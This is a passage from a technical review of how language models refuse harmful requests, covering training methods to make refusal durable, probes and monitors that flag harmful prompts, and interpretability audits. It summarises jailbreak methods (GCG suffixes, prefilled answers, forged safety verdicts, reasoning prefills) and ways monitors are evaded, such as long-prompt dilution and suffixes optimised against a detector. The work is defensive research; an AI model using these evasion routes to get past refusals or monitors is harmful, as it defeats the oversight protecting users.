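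Maths accuracy at full depth is the same as before training, but at one loop it falls from 0.433 to 0.300. It falls about as far when the loss applies only to the last loop, so random depths probably don't cause the drop.

The advantage of random loops held across three random seeds. The one-loop gap averaged 0.430 with random loops and 0.066 with the last loop only, and the two ranges didn't overlap. The 0.118 in the table is the best of the three last-loop runs.

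Results on Huginn-0125 are more mixed. Random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, whereas last-loop training let it reach 19.4% at four loops. But at one loop, the model trained with random loops refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate (a refusal gap of 0.003). From four loops up, its refusal gap was slightly smaller than with last-loop training (0.532 against 0.570 at full depth).

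Azizi and colleagues also tested Ouro-1.4B with two attack templates absent from the training data, an instruction not to refuse and a request to play an amoral character. Both training methods reduced the highest rate of harmful compliance at any depth, from 35.4% to below 9% under the first template and from 72.1% to below 24% under the second. Because both methods worked, the refusal examples probably account for most of the improvement. Under the second template, refusals of harmless requests at full depth also rose, from 13.4% to at least 37.6%.

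### Spreading refusal over attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked attention heads by how strongly they wrote along the refusal direction. Switching off the top 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads turned some refusals into detailed harmful answers. They propose switching heads off at random during training so that refusal can't depend on a few particular heads.

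For each harmful training prompt, every attention head in every layer had a 50% chance of being turned off, and training doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average signal the same size. All heads stayed on for harmless prompts. The training data included only 256 harmful instructions, mixed with harmless instructions and the models' own earlier answers to those harmless instructions.

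After training, harmful output rose much more gradually as Huang and colleagues removed the most important heads. Resistance to prompt attacks also improved greatly. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
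| Qwen-7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

Over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points in any model, although Llama-2 already refused 79% of them. The main weakness is that the comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on refusals. Repeating the training with every head switched on would show whether it does.

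Random head removal should also affect the length of the paths that refusal takes. If any one of five parallel heads can cause a refusal, at least one stays on in 97% of training steps, whereas a refusal that needs five heads in sequence has all of them on in only 3%. The training therefore favours parallel heads over long chains of heads. It doesn't discourage long chains of MLPs, because MLPs always stay on.

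### Spreading refusal over output tokens

Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training is "only a few tokens deep", measured this on harmful answers. For each position $k$ in the answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ denotes a model's probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was small after the first few tokens, so once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would. Conversely, a pretrained model will often continue with a refusal if someone starts its answer with "I cannot".

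The index $k$ counts output tokens, not layers, so a change that lasts for the whole reply could still involve only one block at each token.

The corresponding remedy is to train on recovery after a bad start. Qi and colleagues paired a harmful request $x$ with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, then trained the model to continue with a refusal $r$. In effect, training maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

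with $k$ varying between examples and sometimes equal to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. The trained model became much harder to attack by writing the start of the answer for it, and it also resisted some other prompt attacks better. Recovery training gives the model a new chance to refuse at each token.

Protecting refusal from later fine-tuning requires a different method. If fine-tuning does most of its damage to the opening of the reply, that opening needs protection. Qi and colleagues designed a second training objective that limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens. This helps refusal last, but it doesn't extend refusal beyond those tokens.

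SafeHold, the defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, has a similar purpose. It preserves the model's preference for refusing at the start of a reply and reinforces whole refusal sequences during fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning had made all five models less likely to open with a refusal, and SafeHold restored much of the lost probability. Words such as "sorry" also became readable again in the later layers, where undefended fine-tuning had produced affirmative and code-related words. These measurements concern the first token and the late layers, so they don't show how many computational steps the restored refusal takes.

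### Strengthening the circuit that already exists

Chu and colleagues avoid training altogether. After finding the detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads described earlier, they multiply what each writes to the residual stream by a constant. For a component with output weights $W$, the change is simply

$$W \leftarrow \alpha W$$

with a separate $\alpha$ for each of the three groups. Scaling any one group improved safety, and scaling all three together improved it more. Across six models, the average share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7% under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%.

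About 30% of attacked requests still drew unsafe replies. The safety score counts as safe any reply that a classifier judges harmless, including a broken or evasive one, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure over-refusal.

Scaling favours longer paths only in that it gives more of the total weight to those that pass through the whole circuit. It doesn't change the length of any path. If each group's outputs grow by 20%, the contribution of a path through one scaled component also grows by 20%, at least in a linear approximation. The contribution of a path through a detection head, a safety neuron and a refusal head grows by $1.2^3 - 1$, or 73%.

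Yu and colleagues find a refusal circuit in the pretrained model and let safety training change only the MLP weights inside it. Their results for Llama-3-8B, trained to imitate refusals, show both the method's appeal and its main problem.

| Training | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Harmful compliance, XSTest | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% |
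| Circuit only | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% |

Circuit-only training makes the model much safer on HarmBench, with almost no over-refusal. But on XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, the trained model complies with harmful prompts nearly as often as the untrained one. Over-refusal may be low partly because the model refuses only obviously harmful prompts.

The choice of circuit matters. Over four runs, models still complied with an average of 20.3% of harmful HarmBench requests when randomly chosen neurons were trained, compared with 5.5% when the same number of neurons in the circuit were trained. Independent searches found very different circuits, so there are probably many good sets of neurons to train for refusal. The main experiments use plain harmful requests, so they test durability against prompts only weakly and don't test the other two kinds of durability.

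*HARC* trains the model's directions for harm detection and refusal to stay coupled, so that representing a request as harmful should also push the model towards refusing. The method is meant to resist prompt-based attacks, and the paper explicitly excludes adversarial fine-tuning and weight editing from the attacks it covers.

### Safety training during pretraining

Li and colleagues start with pretraining because they think safety learned only at the end of training is easier to undo. They built an artificial world of invented drugs to test the obvious approach of removing harmful text from the pretraining data. Some statements describe what a drug does, and others identify which drug causes a given condition. A request counts as harmful only if it asks how to cause a dangerous condition.

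Removing every statement that directly answers a harmful request from the training data didn't stop the model from being able to answer it. A model trained on "drug B leads to heart failure" could still work out what causes heart failure. The model gave a harmful reply 30.6% of the time when the start of the answer was written for it, and it complied with 43.2% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of dangerous conditions brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

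Li and colleagues instead inserted a short safety verdict into the training text at regular intervals. A small classifier labelled each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the text ended after an "Unsafe" label. The model learned to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text. Later fine-tuning kept this format, with one verdict on the request before the reply and others throughout the reply. In the artificial world, this cut harmful replies to 7.6% when the experimenters wrote the start of the answer and to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

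They then pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary educational text. It was less vulnerable than a model with the usual safety training to prompt attacks, prefilled answers, and both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. Of the methods here, this is the strongest attempt to protect against both prompt attacks and later fine-tuning. But the model is much smaller than current ones, and the verdicts take up space in every reply.

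In one version of the prefilling attack in the artificial world, the experimenters forged the verdict by starting the reply with "Safe". The 7.6% is the higher of the success rates for this version and one with a different opening, so a false verdict usually wasn't enough to get a harmful answer. The model must have had other ways to stop, such as later verdicts in the reply or a refusal that didn't depend on any verdict.

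### Whether any method lengthens refusal's paths

None of these studies measured path length before and after training. Their tests do cover different kinds of durability.

| Method | Prompt attacks | Reduced depth | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-loop training | Two templates | Yes | No |
| Random head removal | Yes | No | No |
| Recovery after a bad start | Yes | No | With a separate objective |
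| Weight scaling | Yes | No | No |
| Circuit-only training | Plain requests only | No | No |
| Verdicts in pretraining | Yes | No | Yes |

Random-loop training, the method for handling reduced depth, probably favours shorter paths. When it applies the loss after the first loop of Ouro-1.4B, refusal has to form in one pass through the model's 24 layers, rather than the four passes of a full run. A path that needs all four loops can't help reduce the loss on three-quarters of the examples. The full-depth model can still use long paths, but the training also encourages ones that finish early. Random head removal similarly discourages long chains of heads.

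Written verdicts are the best candidate for a longer path. A verdict, like any token the model writes, can extend a path into the next run, so in a 64-block model a refusal that depends on one could pass through as many as 128 blocks. Recovery training also allows longer paths, since the model can respond to harmful text it has already written. These paths are possible by design, but refusals may not use them. An experimenter could test this by changing only the verdict and measuring how often the reply changes. The forged verdicts come close to this test, and their low success rate suggests that long paths through the verdict work alongside other paths and don't replace them.

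Researchers could test whether each kind of training lengthens the refusal paths within a single run by using the method described earlier to split the refusal log-odds by path length before and after training. An increase in the number of heads or neurons involved in refusal would not show that the paths had lengthened, because the additional ones could all be adding short paths.

Longer paths may not make refusal more durable. If an attack leaves each step of a five-step chain with a 98% chance of working, the whole chain works 90% of the time. With five short parallel routes that each work only 60% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time, provided their failures are independent. Longer paths might still help if the extra steps let the model interpret a disguised request that would fool all five short routes.

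## What path length means for reading and monitoring refusal

In most of the open models tested so far, harm can be detected in earlier layers than refusal, so the right layer to examine depends on the purpose. A monitor should read the harm signal where it is clearest. Explaining refusal requires finding the signals that later blocks use, which may be in other layers. An edit meant to strengthen refusal has to act on the step between the harm signal and refusal. All three can go wrong if a researcher assumes that the layer where a probe works best is the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

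### A probe that flags harmful requests

The last marker is a convenient but risky place to monitor, because an attack that turns a refusal into an answer usually has to change the residual stream there. The request's own tokens are safer because they can't attend to later tokens, so text added after the request can't change their vectors.

The detector in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reads harm at the last token of the request. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, the Qwen2 version was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that classifies unsafe text. The harm signal also remained after fine-tuning the model to accept harmful instructions.

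A middle layer is a reasonable default for a monitor to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor can also read every layer at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, and about 1.4% of the attacks in the test set got through. Using fewer layers let more through. The probe also keeps reading while the model writes, which helps with attacks that hide the harm until the answer begins.

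How a probe combines tokens can matter more than its depth. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts, some of nearly a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. The probe they selected, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3%. Relying on peaks can also cause false alarms, as with one variant that missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

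High accuracy on prompts like those in training doesn't show that a probe has learned what harm is. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token in the last layer and got at least 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On new harmful datasets, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. The probes classified most of the new harmful prompts as harmless. A different threshold might partly fix this.

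In a second, more convincing test, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts, but at most 17% when the same harmless content was paraphrased. Phrasing may also account for some of the accuracy of the probes that detected harm after one loop of Ouro. A monitor should therefore be tested on new datasets and on harmless prompts worded like harmful ones before anyone trusts its score.

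### Detecting attacks across layers and tokens

In May 2026, Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO based on the patching experiments described earlier, in which the effect of harm moved to deeper layers at later tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copying activations at the token just after the harmful word made the model refuse over 60% of harmless prompts at the best layers, compared with about 30% when copying at the last token. The researchers call this pattern a refusal trajectory and argue that a monitor reading only the last token misses its strongest part.

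SALO takes as input the residual stream at every prompt token, from layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Small filters scan three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens at a time. The detector combines the strongest response from each filter into one score. It has fewer than 20 million parameters and was trained on about 5,500 prompts, with known jailbreaks removed.

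The baselines were a linear probe, a filter for improbable text (the perplexity filter), a gradient-based detector (GradSafe) and a method that randomly alters the prompt (SmoothLLM). The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the three models.

| Detector | Plain requests | Prefilled answer | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0–1.5% | 0–43.7% | 100% | 0–67.2% |
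| GradSafe | 88.1–100% | 0–12.0% | 17.7–76.4% | 2.0–76.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 58.1–94.4% | 42.9–66.5% | 55.8–94.6% | 1.6–82.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.4–99.0% | 68.1–96.5% | 64.2–82.9% | 32.0–99.2% |
| SALO | 98.3–99.0% | 98.8–99.4% | 85.4–96.5% | 98.8–100% |

SALO's highest miss rate is 14.6%, on GCG attacks against Llama. Its largest gain over the linear probe on GCG is 25.5 percentage points, on Mistral, although the paper reports a gain of up to 75% in its text. Without an attack, SALO has no clear advantage over the probe. Its AUC on XSTest is 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the probe.

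These rates come with a 10% false-positive rate on the harmful-looking but harmless prompts in XSTest. If that rate held for all traffic and one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary requests but don't measure them.

The results are stronger evidence for searching many positions than for the idea of a trajectory. A version of SALO that examined each layer and token in isolation detected 80.0% of GCG attacks on Llama, compared with 85.4% for the full version, and 98.0% of AutoDAN attacks, compared with 100%. When SALO averaged the responses instead of keeping the strongest one, AutoDAN detection fell to zero. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding one strong signal somewhere in the prompt.

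A GCG suffix comes after the request, so it can't erase the signal at the request's tokens, but detection on Llama fell from 98.3% to 85.4%. Some of the suffix's own activations probably count as evidence of a harmless prompt. In a test on 70 prompts with suffixes also optimised to evade SALO, detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. The model also gave fewer harmful answers, 7.0% instead of 25.7%, because many of the suffixes garbled the request. The attack ran for only 50 steps with one setting, so an attacker who ran it longer or tried other settings might do better.

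### Information the model never uses

The main objection to probes is that they can read information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. *Before the Choice* (2026) traces this objection to work from 2021 that found probes could accurately recover properties a model didn't need for its task. Other work from that year removed the information a probe had found and measured whether behaviour changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

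Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe reads and what affects the model's answer, using a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the residual stream into features and ranked them twice, by how closely each matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. Only 11% to 14% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The features that ranked highly only for the probe therefore had some influence, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

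This is a serious problem for explaining refusal but a much smaller one for monitoring, because a monitor only has to recognise harmful requests and can use any information that helps. A monitor may even work better if it doesn't rely on the same computational path as the model's refusal. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's refusal and 10% get past the monitor. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the monitor reads the same refusal coordinate that the attack suppresses, the figure could be as high as 10%.

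Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a related case. They trained their probe on a separate classifier's verdicts, not on the model's refusals. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other, and combining the probe with one external classifier worked best. They didn't compare the probe's errors with the model's own failures to refuse, but the argument depends on that comparison.

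The reply also doesn't address the problem of phrasing. A monitor can work whether or not the model uses the signal being monitored, but that signal still has to track harm.

### An audit that claims to have found the refusal mechanism

An auditor can't rely on the layer where a probe scores highest. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) shows this for a property other than refusal, how expert Llama-3.3-70B takes its conversation partner to be. A probe read this best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. Inserting the activation difference between two levels of expertise at layer 8 had 1% of the full effect on a read-out at the last layer. Inserting it at layer 36 had 86% of the full effect, although the probe was close to guessing by layer 40.

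Part of that rise comes from the method itself, because a change inserted near the read-out has fewer layers in which to fade. But the late insertions also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens, while insertions at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers one model and 28 artificial conversations.

An audit of refusal should therefore intervene at a range of layers, both at the request's tokens and at the last marker (or throughout the reasoning, if the model reasons first). The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that patching harmful content in at layer 16 raised the refusal signal, but patching it out there didn't lower it. Patching it out at earlier layers did lower the signal, so refusal seems to be already determined by layer 16.

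If removing a component stops refusals and leaves harmless answers intact, the model needs that component to refuse the tested prompts, but this doesn't show what information the component uses. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson studied this question in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson paired 42 requests with similar ones that call for the opposite moral verdict, then swapped activations within each pair along only some of those directions. The table shows what share of a full swap's effect these partial swaps had on two signals, one for refusing and one for judging a request right or wrong.

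| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo uses the harm signal and ignores most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

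The negative half of that conclusion is better supported than the positive half. About three-quarters of what moves refusal lies outside all 16 moral directions, and the harm direction accounts for only a third, so most of the input to refusal is still unidentified. The gap between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. It is 0.21 on a summary measure, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39.

The other models differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. The harm direction alone gave 59%, so refusal in this model draws on much broader moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, at 54% against 38% for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to be conclusive. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. Its refusal direction during reasoning had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction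 and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content.

These differences affect what an intervention changes besides refusal. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo eliminated refusal and hardly affected the accuracy of its moral judgments. In Llama, removing it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%. An auditor who checked only refusal rates would miss the drop in Llama's accuracy.

### An edit meant to strengthen refusal

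An edit should target layers where the model represents harm but doesn't reliably turn it into refusal. *HARC* chooses the layers where the two directions are most clearly separate, which are layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B. It reads harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the last marker, then reads both again over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harmful prompts, training minimises

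$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the stream and one of the two directions, and $m$ is the target level. For harmless prompts, training pushes both similarities down to zero or below. The table compares the results with ordinary training on the same prompts. Attack success is an average over four attacks.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless refused, XSTest |
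|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| HARC on Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The edit clearly makes these models safer against the attacks tested. It is less certain whether it couples harm to refusal, because the formula rewards each signal separately and a model could satisfy it by raising both without one driving the other. A direct test would add the harm direction before and after training and compare how much refusal rises. HARC also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, while the ordinary training didn't, and this could explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

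The failures fit the idea that the edit amplifies a signal the model already has. Hiding requests in code leaves little harm signal to amplify, and the edit reduced that attack's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama. *HARC* also reports that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the edit.

### From small open models to the largest systems

Most of the causal evidence on refusal comes from open models with roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters. The broad finding that harm can be detected inside a model probably holds more widely, since Cunningham and colleagues used a probe as the first stage of a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. However, the monitor's success isn't evidence about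 how Claude itself produces a refusal.

The weaknesses of probes also appear in larger models. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B detected between 0.4% and 36% of the prompts in new harmful datasets, no better than those for smaller models. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

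Relative depth might transfer between models, although layer numbers don't. *HARC* scored each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B for how well it suited the edit, and the two curves nearly matched when plotted against the fraction of total depth. In the 70B model, the edit cut the success rate of code attacks from 69% to 24% and that of the other three attacks to under 1%. This is encouraging, but the two models belong to the same family. Hu and colleagues haven't tested whether their choice of layers carries over to models with 70 billion parameters or more.

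The finding about which information refusal depends on is the least safe to extrapolate. OLMo and Llama are almost the same size but had opposite results, so family and training can matter more than scale. Reasoning can also change whether a model refuses. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance by starting the model's reasoning with an argument that the request was acceptable. Starting it with the opposite argument made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests tested. Open models of around 70 billion parameters are the obvious next place to repeat the swapping experiment, because researchers can already patch their activations.
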